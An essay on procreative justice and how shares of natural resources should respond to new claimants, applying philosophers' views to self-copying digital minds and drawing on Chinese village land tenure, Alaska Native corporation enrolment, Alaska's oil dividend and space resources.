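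B caused neither arrival, so it looks odd from B's side to lose 10 units to D and none to C. The difference is that nobody is responsible for D's arrival, so everyone has to contribute to D's share.

In practice, almost every newcomer is somebody's child, and few arrive as D does. The theory would therefore work much like a fixed share, with each family providing for its own newcomers. If every couple had two children and passed on its two shares, the size of a share would never change. It is harder to say who should provide for children whose births were unplanned, a question Steiner and Vallentyne leave open, or for a thousand copies of a digital mind started by a software error.

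### If storks brought babies

Steiner and Vallentyne cite several earlier writers who would charge parents. One is Bruce Ackerman, whose *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980) requires each new citizen to receive at least as much material wealth as earlier citizens did. Recalculating shares of a constant pool violates that requirement whenever the population grows. Somebody has to give up resources so that the newcomer's share is as large as earlier ones, and Ackerman assigns that duty to the parents.

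The best-known statement of the view is in Eric Rakowski's *Equal Justice* (1991). *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford 2023) quotes his remark that babies "are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Rakowski asks what right two people have to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share by having a child after a just division. If storks did bring babies, the babies would be like D, and everyone would have to make room for them. Rakowski also charges people who have a child through carelessness, so he would presumably charge the owner of the faulty software.

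Vallentyne (2002) defends a similar rule on different grounds in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*. He argues that people who create a child owe her only the prospect of a life worth living. A parent who can offer a poor but worthwhile life does not wrong the child by creating her, because her alternative was no life at all. Creators owe more to other people. A badly off child has the same claim to equality as anyone else, so others must either give up more to help her or receive less help themselves, and her creator must compensate them for this loss.

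Vallentyne supports this by imagining someone who creates millions of people by cloning, all with lives barely worth living. If everyone had to share the cost of raising their prospects, everyone would become poor. He thinks it grossly implausible that anyone may impoverish others this way. His charge depends on how the newcomer's prospects compare with other people's, so the parents of a child with excellent prospects might owe nothing. Under the 2009 rule, people who deliberately create a newcomer always owe a full share of natural resources.

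Vallentyne also distinguishes the creator from the biological parent, so if someone is cloned against her will, the people who arranged the cloning owe for the clone and she does not. Meijers (2020), in *The Value in Procreation*, defines the procreator as the person whose desire for a new life leads to the act, which means the intended parents rather than the surrogate or the doctor. By that definition, a customer who orders ninety copies of a digital mind is their creator, and the copied mind is a creator only if it wanted them too.

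Paula Casal and Andrew Williams defended charging parents in a 1995 article, *Rights, Equality, and Procreation*, and again in a later chapter, *Equality of resources and procreative justice* (2004). As Elford quotes the chapter, they would let people choose the size of their families but hold that "some injustice exists" if resources then pass from others to the children. Ideally, the children's shares would come only from their parents' shares. Casal and Williams draw on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagines shipwreck survivors auctioning an island's resources for clamshells, so that the price of each person's bundle reflects what the others would have given for it. Dworkin thinks it unfair for Louis, who has deliberately acquired expensive tastes, to expect the others to pay for them. Casal and Williams think parents who ask others to share the costs of their children are like Louis.

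Casal and Williams's principle conflicts with Steiner's earlier scheme, described by Anderson, of giving each person an equal share on reaching adulthood. Suppose ten adults share 100 units equally, and one couple has two children who then come of age. If everyone contributes equally to the children's shares, all twelve have about 8.3 units, and the eight other adults each lose about 1.7 because of the couple's decision. The principle allows the children's shares but rules out those eight losses, so the couple should give up all 20 of their units and the others should keep 10 each. By 2009 Steiner had come to much the same view, and his joint paper with Vallentyne cites Casal and Williams's chapter in its support.

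### Worse off than whom?

Elford argues that fairness alone does not require parents to pay. Many egalitarians think it unfair for someone to be worse off than others through no choice of her own. If A, B and C share the 60 units equally, B's share falls from 30 to 20. This leaves B worse off than before but no worse off than A or C, so it is not unfair in this sense.

A defender of the creator-pays rule can answer that B has suffered bad luck, whereas A has only got what he chose. Elford replies that this difference in luck is not unfair if both had the same opportunities. When Isobel applies for a job that Abi has already applied for, Abi's chances drop through no choice of her own, but nobody thinks this is unfair if the job was equally open to both. Likewise, if B could have had a child on the same terms as A, sharing the cost of A's child need not be unfair to B.

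Another difficulty, as Serena Olsaretti (quoted by Elford) points out, is that Rakowski's question about fair shares takes for granted how large a fair share is. If B's share is fixed at 30, 20 is too little, but if it depends on how many people there are, 20 is what B should have. The creator-pays rule therefore cannot settle the choice between fixed and recalculated shares, because the argument for it already assumes that A's choices don't change B's fair share. Olsaretti concludes in the abstract of *Children as negative externalities?* that various possible justifications for making parents pay the full cost are unsuccessful.

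Elford argues that anyone who wants to charge parents needs a separate account of which costs people must bear themselves, since nobody bears all the costs they create. A person who goes shopping on a Saturday, for example, makes the shops more crowded for everyone else and owes them nothing for it. Elford does not conclude that parents should pay nothing.

Vallentyne's cloning example suggests that when the number of claimants grows very fast, those who create new claimants should bear the resulting loss. An equal opportunity to create claimants is worth little if everyone who uses it makes everyone else poorer. Suppose ten claimants have 90 units each, and each may make ten copies of themselves, with the total then redivided equally. Anyone who makes no copies still loses resources to the others' copies, so all ten have a reason to make them, and shares fall from 90 units to about 8. The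 argument is much weaker for families who have two or three children over several decades. Sharing the loss is then much easier to justify, particularly if the children turn out to benefit others.

### Children who pay their way

Children grow up to work, pay taxes and look after the old. Some defenders of sharing argue that people who enjoy these benefits without helping to pay for them are free riders. If C's work will be worth 12 units to B, then B could contribute 12 units to C's share and A the other 18. B would be no worse off than before C existed. This argument justifies a contribution from B only up to the value of the benefit B receives.

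Casal and Williams accept that parents whose children benefit other people may not be imposing a cost on those people. But according to Elford, they also hold that people owe something in return for a benefit only if someone intended to provide it, and few couples have children in order to support other people's pensions.

Elford suggests an argument that avoids this problem. If a firefighter is hurt on the job, one reason not to leave her to pay the hospital bill is that fighting fires is generally valuable, whether or not she saved anyone that day. Having children might be a similar kind of choice. Elford doesn't develop the idea, and it would need some limit on numbers, since having ninety children may not be valuable even if having two is.

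Neither argument applies well to copies made for profit. The firm that owns a digital mind is already paid for the mind's work. Customers gain if more copies make that work cheaper, and a fair charge would take their gain into account. But if wages are close to the cost of running a mind, one more copy probably benefits customers by far less than a full share is worth.

Elford also mentions Patrick Tomlin's proposal that children should pay their own costs later in life. That might be reasonable for schooling, but it makes no sense for an equal share of natural resources, because a newcomer who receives 30 units and must pay back 30 ends up with no share. A digital mind that began life owing its maker the price of its existence would also be uncomfortably close to an indentured labourer.

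### Parents who are already poor

A rich couple can easily pay a charge of one full share, but the same charge would ruin a poor couple. Vallentyne replies that it matters how the parents became poor. If they started with average prospects and then gambled or preferred leisure to work, he thinks the charge is one more result of their choices. If they started with below-average prospects, he thinks they are entitled to compensation that takes the cost of children into account, so in principle they suffer no net disadvantage.

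This reply depends on somebody paying the compensation. In a country that does nothing for people with bad starts, the charge would make an existing injustice worse. Elford notes that the debate assumes an otherwise just distribution, and that without one there may be other good reasons to support parents, especially single parents and women.

Charging parents can also hurt the child, who lives in the household that pays. In a passage Meijers quotes, Casal and Williams imagine legislators who decline to tax such parents more heavily because it would be unjust to the children. The parents still act unjustly towards everyone else, even though they do not pay the extra tax.

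Firms that copy digital minds raise a similar problem. If a firm must pay for each copy every year it runs, the firm can save money by switching copies off. If the firm instead made a single payment that belonged to the copy from its first day, it would not have this reason to switch the copy off.

### Ninety copies and 900 units

Steiner and Vallentyne hold that if a newcomer's creator is dead or too poor to provide the newcomer's share, everyone else has a duty to provide it. Each person gives up very little if this happens rarely. In a population of a million, making up one missing share of 30 units would take 0.00003 units from each person.

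Suppose ten digital minds hold 90 units each, a pool of 900, and one of them makes 90 copies of itself. If each copy is a separate claimant, the copier owes the copies 8,100 units but has only 90. Full shares for all hundred minds would require 9,000 units, ten times the pool. The table shows several ways to divide the 900 units.

| Rule | Each of the other nine | The copier | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
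| Copier and copies split the copier's share | 90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Copier gives up everything, others give nothing | 90 | 0 | 1 |
| Copier gives up everything, others make up equal shares | 9.09 | 0 | 9.09 |
| Everyone shares equally | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Others give only enough for a minimum of 2 | 79.8 | 2 | 2 |

If the duty to step in has no limit, the other nine's shares fall from 90 units each to 9.09, compared with 9 if the copier were not charged at all. The charge makes little difference because the copier's own share covers only the first of its ninety copies.

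The charge may not deter the copier either. The copier loses 90 units, but its copies together gain about 818, so a mind that cared about its copies as much as about itself would consider copying well worthwhile.

The nine would do much better if they had to provide only a minimum. Suppose a mind needs 2 units to keep running. The copier and its copies together need 182 units and have 90, so the nine give about 10.2 each. Steiner and Vallentyne would not accept this, because the nine would still have far more than the copies. A minimum also fails if the copying continues, because once there are 440 copies, all 450 minds are down to 2 units, including the nine who never copied themselves.

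If no one had a duty to step in, the copies would have about half of what they need and would soon stop running, even though they chose neither their number nor the size of the copier's estate.

Political philosophers have argued over a similar case between countries. *Citizens in Appropriate Numbers* (Meijers 2017) discusses John Rawls's example of two countries that start out equally prosperous. The population levels off in one, which David Miller calls Condominium, and keeps growing in the other, Procreatia. Some decades later, Condominium is much richer. Rawls thinks Condominium owes no transfers, because each people is responsible for its own decisions. Meijers objects that Procreatia's citizens did not make their ancestors' decisions. Holding them responsible can be justified only as an incentive for governments to plan ahead, and if the incentive fails, the descendants of those who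 made the decisions may still be entitled to help.

The ninety copies are in the same position as those descendants. Promising to rescue them gives the copier less reason to stop, and refusing punishes minds that did nothing wrong. Making creators pay for new claimants before creating them avoids this choice.

### A baby every few minutes

If Shulman and Bostrom's imaginary reactor produced a baby every five minutes, one person could have about 105,000 children in a year. If each child needed $12,000 a year, supporting them would cost about $1.3 billion annually. Suing the parent for child support would be pointless. Current law can let parents decide how many children to have partly because pregnancy is slow.

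Shulman and Bostrom suggest two remedies. Before creating a child, prospective parents might have to post a bond, a deposit large enough to meet the child's needs. Or the state might allocate a limited number of reproductive permits.

If the bond were only the 2 units that each copy needs, the copier could post it for 44 copies and still have 2 units to live on. The bonds would cover every copy's needs and so protect the welfare budget. But there would now be 54 claimants, and if the copies still had a right to equal shares, everyone's share would fall to 16.7 units. Protecting the other nine claimants from this dilution would take a bond of 90 units per copy, which would limit the copier to one copy.

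Even a full bond would not stop the population from growing. The first copy, now holding 90 units, could pass them on to a copy of its own, which could do the same. After ninety rounds there would be a hundred minds and still only ten shares. The ninety minds without shares would each have given one away, and on Steiner and Vallentyne's view they would have no right to another. If they couldn't earn a living, someone would again have to decide whether to rescue them. The rule could prevent this by also requiring creators to keep enough to live on, so they could create a new claimant only after earning or receiving something extra.

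Bonds for digital minds would also have to last a very long time. If a mind costs $100 a year to run, a deposit of $2,000 earning 5 per cent would support it indefinitely. If the return fell to 2.5 per cent, the interest would pay only half the cost.

A creator might try to avoid the deposit by making one mind that is eager to copy itself and leaving it to break the rules. Under Vallentyne's theory, creators are partly liable for the wrongs their adult offspring commit, in proportion to how much the creators contributed to the risk. Someone who creates a being that is virtually certain to violate others' rights is liable for virtually all the harm. Applied to copying, this principle would require a much larger deposit for a mind that is likely to multiply than for one that isn't.

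Permits limit the number of new claimants directly. If ten claimants share 900 units and the state issues one permit a year, there will be twenty claimants after ten years with 45 units each, and everyone can plan for it. The limit has to apply to the total number of permits, because if every claimant received one a year, including the new ones, the population could double annually.

Creators don't need to be rich to get a permit unless the state auctions permits, in which case large firms would probably buy most of them. But a permit gives the newcomer nothing to live on, so a state might reasonably ask for a bond as well. It would also have to decide what to do about copies made without a permit. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. Denying these copies resource shares would also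 reduce the incentive, but it would punish them for someone else's offence.

### Copying and reproductive liberty

Meijers does not regard procreation as a basic liberty like freedom of conscience, because although being unable to have children rules out some plans for life, so does being unable to own a Ferrari. He still thinks the value of procreation to people gives a strong case for supporting it, and he notes that enforcing limits on births can violate basic rights, such as bodily integrity, and affects women more than men.

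The objection from bodily integrity is much weaker when there is no pregnancy. An official who locks a reactor or refuses a copying permit need not touch anyone. But someone would have to check what is running on private computers, and a computer is the nearest thing a digital mind has to a body. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would search the hardware, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. That would keep the mind's secrets from the outside world, but the inspector would still have searched the mind.

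Restrictions on copying might also seem to discriminate against digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom propose testing them by asking whether people would accept such restrictions for humans in similar circumstances. If a bond would be acceptable for humans with reactors, it may be acceptable for digital minds that can copy themselves. They compare this to campaign finance laws, which may limit billionaires' political speech because billionaires can buy so much more of it than other people.

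Equal treatment is harder to define for a digital mind that wants to make only one copy of itself. One baby and one copy each add one claimant, so charging for the copy but not for the baby needs a justification. Policing pregnancy would be intrusive, which is a good reason to exempt parents, but it does not explain why the digital mind should have no exemption of its own.

Giving everyone the same allowance would not solve the problem. If each person may have one child without paying, or two per couple, the human population stays roughly level, because old people die as young ones grow up. Suppose ten digital minds have the same allowance, each copy can make its own copy after a day, and none of them dies. There will be a hundred of them after nine days. The state could bar every newcomer, human or digital, from creating another claimant for its first twenty years. This would affect hardly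 any human parents, but ten digital minds would then take 180 years to become a hundred.

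## Land and dividend shares in China and Alaska

Villages in China and Native corporations in Alaska have tried both fixed and recalculated shares, but in opposite orders. Chinese villages at first redivided farmland as families grew, until national law pushed them towards fixed holdings. Alaska's Native corporations began with a closed list of shareholders, and most of the large ones have since voted to admit people born too late to be on it. Where holdings are fixed, a family has to provide for each child out of what it already has, though neither place charges parents for a newcomer's share.

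### Two mu a head

In the early 1980s, China's collectives stopped farming as teams and gave each household plots to work for itself. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *China's Food and Agriculture*, the land usually belongs to a group of 30 to 40 households, or in some cases to the whole village, and farmers may use it but not sell it.

Many villages gave each household land in proportion to its size and changed the amount when the household grew or shrank. In a village with 100 people and 200 mu of land (a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare), a household of four would get 8 mu. If that household had a baby in the year that a neighbour died, the village could give it the neighbour's 2 mu without changing any other household's land. Villages also made much bigger readjustments, in which every household handed back all its land and received different plots. A family whose size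 had not changed could then lose a field it had manured for years. Steiner's global fund would avoid this by charging rent instead of reallocating land.

Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002), in *Hazards of Expropriation*, find three motives in earlier research for why village leaders in China redivided land: to keep holdings equal as families changed, to move land to households with more workers when few people rented land or hired labour, and to reward or punish farmers over grain quotas and taxes. A village that often redivided its land was therefore not necessarily more committed to equal shares than one that seldom did.

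### The Meitan rule

In 1987 Meitan, a county in the south-western province of Guizhou, began to test a rule under which a household kept the same amount of land whether it gained or lost members.

This rule fixes the household's holding and lets each person's share vary. If a family of four with 8 mu has two more children, each member's share falls from 2 mu to about 1.3. If two members of another family of four with 8 mu die, the survivors have 4 mu each. The rule is especially hard on women who marry. A bride usually moves to her husband's village, while the land allotted for her stays with her parents' household. When villages redivided land by headcount, she could expect a plot in her new home at the next readjustment.

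National policy moved towards Meitan's rule in stages. In 1993 the central government directed villages to guarantee farmers' tenure for thirty years and encouraged them to stop adjusting holdings for births and deaths. A 1998 law made the thirty-year term a legal requirement but allowed isolated adjustments if two-thirds of the villagers' assembly (or of its representatives) agreed and the township and county governments approved. The Rural Land Contract Law of 2002 restricted adjustments to special cases, such as natural disasters. *To reallocate or not* dates the last nationwide reallocation to 1998.

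Land contracts from the 1990s are now expiring, and in 2018 China's legislature provided for extending them by another thirty years. The central government's rural policy document for 2025 expanded province-wide trials in which most households keep the plots they have, and the extensions are continuing in 2026 as more contracts expire. A household that signed in 1998 can expect to hold its land until 2058, when someone born in 1999 will be 59 and may never have received a plot of their own.

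### Farmers who wanted to keep counting

In *Farmers' preferences regarding ownership and land tenure in post-Mao China*, Kung and Liu (1997) found that roughly three in five households preferred the village to keep adjusting land as households changed size, even though any of them might lose land as a result. They surveyed about 800 households in eight counties to test policymakers' assumption that farmers wanted secure tenure.

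Farmers had practical reasons to want land reallocated as families changed size. Land was most families' main protection against hunger, they could not buy more, and nearly every family could expect to grow at some point. A farmer who gave up 2 mu when his mother died might get 2 mu back when his son married. The survey shows that many people will accept dilution in a small village where gains and losses even out over a lifetime. It is weaker evidence about those who would only lose, such as a childless couple or the nine digital minds that never copy themselves.

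### What the threat of losing a field cost

The study by Jacoby and colleagues bears directly on the argument that owners invest more when their title is final. They used a 1995 survey of 727 farm households in 31 villages in Hebei and Liaoning, in north-eastern China, and looked mainly at how farmers fertilised their plots. Organic fertiliser, a mixture of manure, dredged soil and rotted plants, takes days to collect and spread, but one application improves the soil for four or five years, while chemical fertiliser lasts a single season. A farmer who expects to lose a field soon therefore has a reason to skip organic fertiliser but not chemical fertiliser.

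The first comparison was between plots farmed by the same household. Besides collective land, some families had small private plots, which village leaders seldom reallocated. Among 108 households with both kinds, the private plots got more organic fertiliser but no more chemical fertiliser. Private plots also carried other rights, so their greater security might not have caused the difference.

The economists then used records of how long farmers had held their plots to estimate the risk of losing each one. Almost all the variation in risk was between villages, because some leaders redivided land much more often than others. Farmers facing a higher risk used less organic fertiliser, but the risk had no clear effect on their use of chemical fertiliser. Removing the risk entirely would raise demand for organic fertiliser by an estimated 1.35 cubic metres per mu, nearly the same as the gap of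 1.40 between private and collective plots, so fear of losing the land seems to explain most of that gap.

Yet the loss to the economy was small. A cubic metre of organic fertiliser added only about 18 kilograms of maize to the harvest. Jacoby and colleagues calculate that guaranteeing tenure for 15 or 30 years would raise the value of a typical plot by less than 1 per cent. If the fertiliser's effect were twice what they estimated, the gain would still be less than 2 per cent.

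The figure leaves out some investments that insecurity might discourage. Villages rather than households built most canals, terraces and drains, and the survey could not show whether farmers would have planted more orchards on land they were sure to keep. The risk of losing land had no clear effect on land maintenance or crop rotation. The result is also limited to small maize fields, and a mine or power station takes far longer to repay its cost.

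Much of the insecurity came from poor information. On 68 per cent of the collective plots for which farmers answered the question, they did not know when their contract would end. Farmers seemed to put more organic fertiliser on the few plots that leaders had promised them for at least five more years, though the evidence for this was weaker. A village that announced its counts in advance might therefore avoid some of the harm without freezing shares. A freeze would not make farmers secure by itself. Landesa (2011), an organisation that works on land rights, lists readjustment for population change as one of six causes of insecure tenure in China, alongside missing documents, unclear ownership, and officials who take land for too little compensation.

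These results weaken the practical case for fixed shares, at least on farms like these. They would not persuade someone who thinks taking back a family's field is wrong even if it causes no loss. Someone who believes in equal shares could likewise accept a loss much larger than 1 per cent to give every child some land.

### Three villages after the freeze

Fan, Li and Chen (2012), in *Does "no increase nor reduce" land model take account of justice?*, surveyed every household in three Guizhou villages in 2010, more than two decades after the Meitan experiment began. The villages followed the experiment's rule of adding no land for births and removing none for deaths. Farmland per person had a Gini coefficient of 0.52, which is high for land that villages had once handed out by headcount. The coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything.

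Larger households had less land per person, as expected. Households that had gained members through marriage since the freeze also had less, which suggests that incoming wives were not getting land. Households with political connections in the village had more. Fan and colleagues conclude that inheritance and families' own restraint in having children are not enough to keep land roughly equal.

Evidence from three villages cannot establish how much of the inequality the freeze caused. Some of it may be older, and the finding about political connections suggests a cause other than births and deaths. Land also does not fully measure living standards once many people earn wages in cities. Schmidtz would point out that a daughter-in-law with no plot may be better off than her grandparents were with 2 mu each, but so may a neighbour who has the same job and 4 mu.

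### A list that closed at midnight

On 18 December 1971, the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act ended Native peoples' claims to land across Alaska. In return, according to *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, some 44 million acres and almost a billion dollars went to new corporations. These included twelve regional corporations with land and more than 200 smaller ones, mostly for villages. People with at least a quarter Native ancestry who were alive on the day of the Act could enrol. About 78,700 did, and each received up to 100 shares in a regional corporation. White, in *A Tradition of Belonging*, gives the deadline for being born as 11:59 p.m. that day.

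Shareholders could not sell their shares, but they could leave them to heirs, and since 1988 they have been able to give them to close relatives. This spread the same shares over more people. Bristol Bay Native Corporation, in south-western Alaska, began with about 5,500 shareholders and now has about 12,000, even though it issued no shares to descendants until 2025. Its average shareholder now holds about 45 shares, and some descendants inherited none.

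Congress also fixed the shares of whole regions. Each of the twelve regional corporations must pass on 70 per cent of its net revenue from timber and minerals, and all twelve divide the money according to how many people enrolled in each region under the settlement. A corporation that later doubles its membership gets no more of this money, so the same share is spread over twice as many of its own shareholders.

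For people born after 1971, the closed list affected access to land as well as dividends. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes a man named Gatten, who inherited ten shares in the village corporation at Utqiagvik from his mother. The corporation offered house lots to its original shareholders but not to people his age. He had inherited two lots from his grandparents, but both were cut off from roads. When he tried to exchange one, the only lots on offer were beside the town's sewage lagoon. He and others his age also complained that they did not have a full vote on how the corporation managed their ancestral lands.

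### Twenty shares, fifty or a hundred

Amendments to the act later allowed shareholders to vote to admit people born after the deadline. GAO counted five regional corporations that had done so by 2012: Ahtna, Arctic Slope, Doyon, NANA and Sealaska. Calista voted to do so in 2015, and Bristol Bay, Bering Straits and Chugach in October 2025. Nine of the twelve regional corporations now admit descendants. Alaska Public Media found that only about a dozen of some 200 corporations of all kinds had opened their lists by 2021, so most village corporations had not.

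When a corporation opens its list to new shareholders, the shares they receive usually last only for their lifetimes. Sealaska's *Life Estate Enrollment* explains that holders cannot give these shares away or leave them to anyone, and that the shares cease to exist when the holder dies. Original shares can still be inherited indefinitely.

Existing shareholders are diluted more when each newcomer gets more shares. KYUK's *Winter Dividends From Calista* describes Calista's choice of 100 shares as the most generous. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025) offered 50, partly because many original holders had given away some of their own shares. Chugach's *Opening the Rolls* also sets the figure at 50, but only the children of original shareholders qualify, and the corporation will issue them a total of no more than 100,000 shares. Bristol Bay chose 20. The table estimates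 how much each choice reduces an original share's fraction of the total, assuming all original shares still exist and no newcomers have died.

| Corporation | Shares per newcomer | Newcomers | Original shares | New shares | Fall in an original share's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calista | 100 | About 26,100 by late 2025 | 1,330,000 | 2,610,000 | 66% |
| Bering Straits | 50 | About 16,600 expected within five years | 633,000 | 830,000 | 57% |
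| Chugach | 50 | At most 2,000 | 191,000 | 100,000 | 34% |
| Bristol Bay | 20 | Up to 12,000 | 540,000 | 240,000 | 31% |

Calista's dividends per share fell as soon as new shareholders joined. In spring 2017, the corporation paid $5.95 million on about 1.3 million shares, or roughly $458 to someone with 100 shares (Calista Corporation 2017). A year later, after the first newcomers had joined, it expected to pay the same person $246. The autumn dividend also fell. Calista Corporation (2018) announced the largest autumn payment in its history, but it came to only about $87 per 100 shares, compared with about $183 the year before. Annual dividends on an original holding of 100 shares dropped from about $640 to $333.

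Bristol Bay hopes to avoid such a drop. Its chief executive told KDLG that dividends for current shareholders should keep rising (*Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants*, 2025). If all 12,000 eligible descendants enrolled at once, the corporation would have to pay out 44 per cent more in total to keep the dividend per share the same. If total payouts grew by 5 per cent a year, they would take about seven and a half years to rise that much.

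Bering Straits Native Corporation points out that shares that expire at death will eventually slow the dilution. But nearly everyone in the new class was born after 1971, and some are babies, so few of these shares will expire for decades. Chugach's limit works sooner, but it excludes shareholders' grandchildren and creates a new deadline for their children, because if 2,000 of them enrol, any who apply later will get nothing.

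Admitting later generations can leave out some older people. Sealaska's shareholders voted to drop the requirement that descendants have at least one-quarter Native ancestry, and one woman who had held a single share from her grandmother gained 100 more, according to Native News Online. Under federal law, however, Sealaska could drop the requirement only for people born after the 1971 deadline. Descendants born before the deadline who don't meet the requirement can still get shares only by gift or inheritance.

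### Voting to be diluted

Support for opening enrolment grew slowly among Bristol Bay's shareholders. According to Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024), it was 27 per cent in 1984, 47 per cent in 1994 and 69 per cent in 2014, when half of respondents said their support depended on dividends not falling. It was 72 per cent in 2024, though that poll also asked descendants, who stood to gain. At the 2025 meeting, with roughly 60 per cent participation, about 86 per cent voted in favour.

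This could mean that people became more generous, but the electorate had also changed. About 60 per cent of shareholders had received their shares by gift or inheritance, and many had brothers, sisters or cousins with none. Giving each newcomer 20 shares would also dilute existing holdings much less than giving each 100. And about two-thirds of the eligible descendants already hold some shares, so many voters were giving themselves and their children 20 more.

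Some shareholders preferred not to admit new ones. Executives told GAO that their shareholders feared smaller dividends, while others thought new shares were unnecessary because families could already pass on old ones. Each new share at Bering Straits also carries a vote, so issuing more reduces the original holders' influence as well as their income.

The votes show that people will dilute their own shares for the sake of their relatives, but not that the relatives had a right to the shares all along or that those who voted no were defending an injustice. The settlement is also an awkward test of equal claims to natural resources, because it compensated particular peoples for land claims that the United States had ended. Some corporations admit people adopted into shareholders' families, whatever their ancestry, but an Alaskan with neither Native ancestry nor a family tie to a shareholder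 has no claim to a share, whenever she was born. The dividends also include profits from construction, military contracts and other businesses, which are not part of the pool Steiner would divide.

### A dividend for whoever lives there now

Alaska's state government runs a separate scheme that has little to do with ancestry. Since 1976 the state has put part of its oil revenue into the Permanent Fund, and in 1980 the legislature decided to pay residents a dividend from the fund's earnings. Each adult would get one unit for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. At $50 a unit, a resident of one year would receive $50, and one who had been there since statehood would receive $1,050.

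This rule lies between a fixed and a recalculated share. Newcomers get something from the start, and everyone's part of the total shrinks as more people arrive, but the earliest residents always receive the most. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, challenged the rule in court. The US Supreme Court struck it down 8–1 in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

The state argued that the plan would encourage people to stay, give them a reason to manage the fund prudently, and reward past contributions. The Court answered that paying people for years of residence before the plan existed could not serve the first two purposes, and that a state may not divide public benefits among its citizens according to their supposed past contributions. If it could, it might also set taxes or access to schools by length of residence.

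The decision rests on constitutional equality among citizens and on Americans' freedom to move between states. It does not decide who owns the earth, or stop a private corporation such as Bristol Bay from giving founders 100 shares and their grandchildren 20. But the Court did reject the common argument that early arrivals deserve more because they built the place, at least as a reason for a government to pay them more.

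Alaska then switched to equal payments, starting with $1,000 per person in 1982. Residents now generally qualify after one full calendar year, and children receive the same amount as adults. The state counts eligible people every year, so each person receives a recalculated share as income. This is much like what Steiner and Vallentyne's theory would allow, but it covers only people who live in one state.

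Population growth has affected recipients less than markets and politics have. Alaska's dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023, while the state's population hardly changed. The legislature now sets the amount each year and can spend the same money on schools and roads instead. If 600,000 people each receive $1,000, adding one baby reduces each payment by about a sixth of a cent. Few people would notice or resent that loss, whereas someone with 100 shares in Calista lost about $300 in a year and knew why.

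### Paying families by headcount

Both headcount systems reward a family for having another member. In the village of 100 people with 200 mu, a baby raises its family's holding from 8 mu to about 9.9 mu after the next redivision. The extra 1.9 mu comes from the other 96 villagers. An article in China Daily (2000) suggested that land reform could help to "restrain people's desire for procreation". Under the Meitan rule, parents would know that each child had to live on the family's existing plot.

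It is hard to tell whether the rule had this effect. China was limiting births by law at the same time, and rising incomes and migration to cities also tend to reduce family size. The Guizhou survey did not measure whether families had fewer children than they would have had under the old system.

Alaska provides somewhat better evidence. In *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility* (2020), Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly compared the state with a weighted combination of other states that had no dividend. After the payments began, Alaskan women had more births and shorter gaps between them. But adults also received the dividend, so the comparison cannot show whether parents responded to the child's payment or to their own. Women who have children sooner do not necessarily have more in total. Alaska was also having an oil boom, which may have changed who lived there in ways that the other states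 could not match.

Even if the payment for each child did cause some of those births, we cannot use Alaska's families to predict how many digital minds a firm would make if it could collect a dividend for each copy. A payment of $1,000 a year covers only a small part of what a child costs, and pregnancy takes nine months.

None of these populations has grown nearly as fast as digital minds might. The closest is Calista's list of shareholders, which Kasayulie (2025), in *Board Message*, reports tripled in eight years, from 13,000 to 39,100. Much of that growth came from people who were already alive when the shareholders voted, so it is more like a court granting rights to existing digital minds than a wave of copying. In autumn 2025 the corporation admitted 830 new shareholders, just over 100 of them less than a year old.

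Calista also had time to prepare. Its shareholders voted in 2015, and it issued the first new shares in December 2017, at least 23 months later. A population that doubled every month would have grown to more than eight million times its original size before Calista finished processing the first applications.

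## Reserving part of space resources for later claimants

Chinese villages had already distributed their land, and Alaska Native corporations had already issued their shares, before the newcomers arrived. Hardly anyone has taken resources from space yet, so people could still divide some of them now and reserve the rest for later claimants.

Present law does not reserve any part of space for later claimants. Wood (2026), in *Two commons, one pattern*, notes that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls space the "province of all mankind" and bars nations from appropriating it. In practice, he adds, places that belong to everyone tend to go to whoever first arrives with the means to use them. On 3 November 2026 the White House declared the solar system open to a permanent presence by American citizens, according to Salter (2026), in *How do we settle the final frontier?*

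### A quadrillionth each

Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for what humanity should get if the arrival of advanced AI goes well, and they think the case for each is weaker than for the one before. First, everyone should have a fantastically good life, including the option of becoming more than human. Second, everyone should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, the part that spacecraft from Earth could ever reach, assuming no aliens have a claim to it. Third, "incumbent humanity" should control a significant part of the total, such as 10 per cent, with many people sharing in it.

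If the accessible universe holds as much matter as 20 billion galaxies like ours, each with 100 billion stars, a quadrillionth of it is about two million stars. Giving one such share to each of eight billion people would use 0.0008 per cent of the total. The table compares this with larger allocations, also divided equally among eight billion people.

| Part of the total for people alive now | Each person's share, in quadrillionths of the total | Stars per person |
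|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% | 1 | 2 million |
| 0.01% | 12.5 | 25 million |
| 10% | 12,500 | 25 billion |
| 100% | 125,000 | 250 billion |

Whether the minimum can be maintained as the population grows depends on who counts as "everyone." If only people alive today count, the minimum is a fixed share. If every new digital mind also counts, the shares could run out, because the universe contains only a quadrillion of them. Eight billion claimants would reach that number after about 17 doublings, which would take less than a year and a half if the population doubled every month.

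Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of including the dead, whose wishes the living could carry out and whom future technology might replicate. About 110 billion people have died. If they and the living had equal claims to humanity's 10 per cent, each living person's share would fall from 12,500 quadrillionths to about 850. A more modest suggestion is to give past generations slightly over 1 per cent of humanity's part, which would reduce living people's shares very little. A replica of a dead person would presumably be a new claimant, so somebody would have to decide whether it inherited the dead person's share or received another.

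Distance is a more immediate difficulty. If resources are spread evenly, giving everyone a quadrillionth of them would require all the resources in a sphere with a radius of more than 300 million light-years. Only around ten million stars lie within 1,000 light-years of Earth, or one for every 800 people. Most of a minimum share would therefore be out of reach for millions of years, so the share could not cover a digital mind's or a person's near-term expenses, such as next month's electricity bill.

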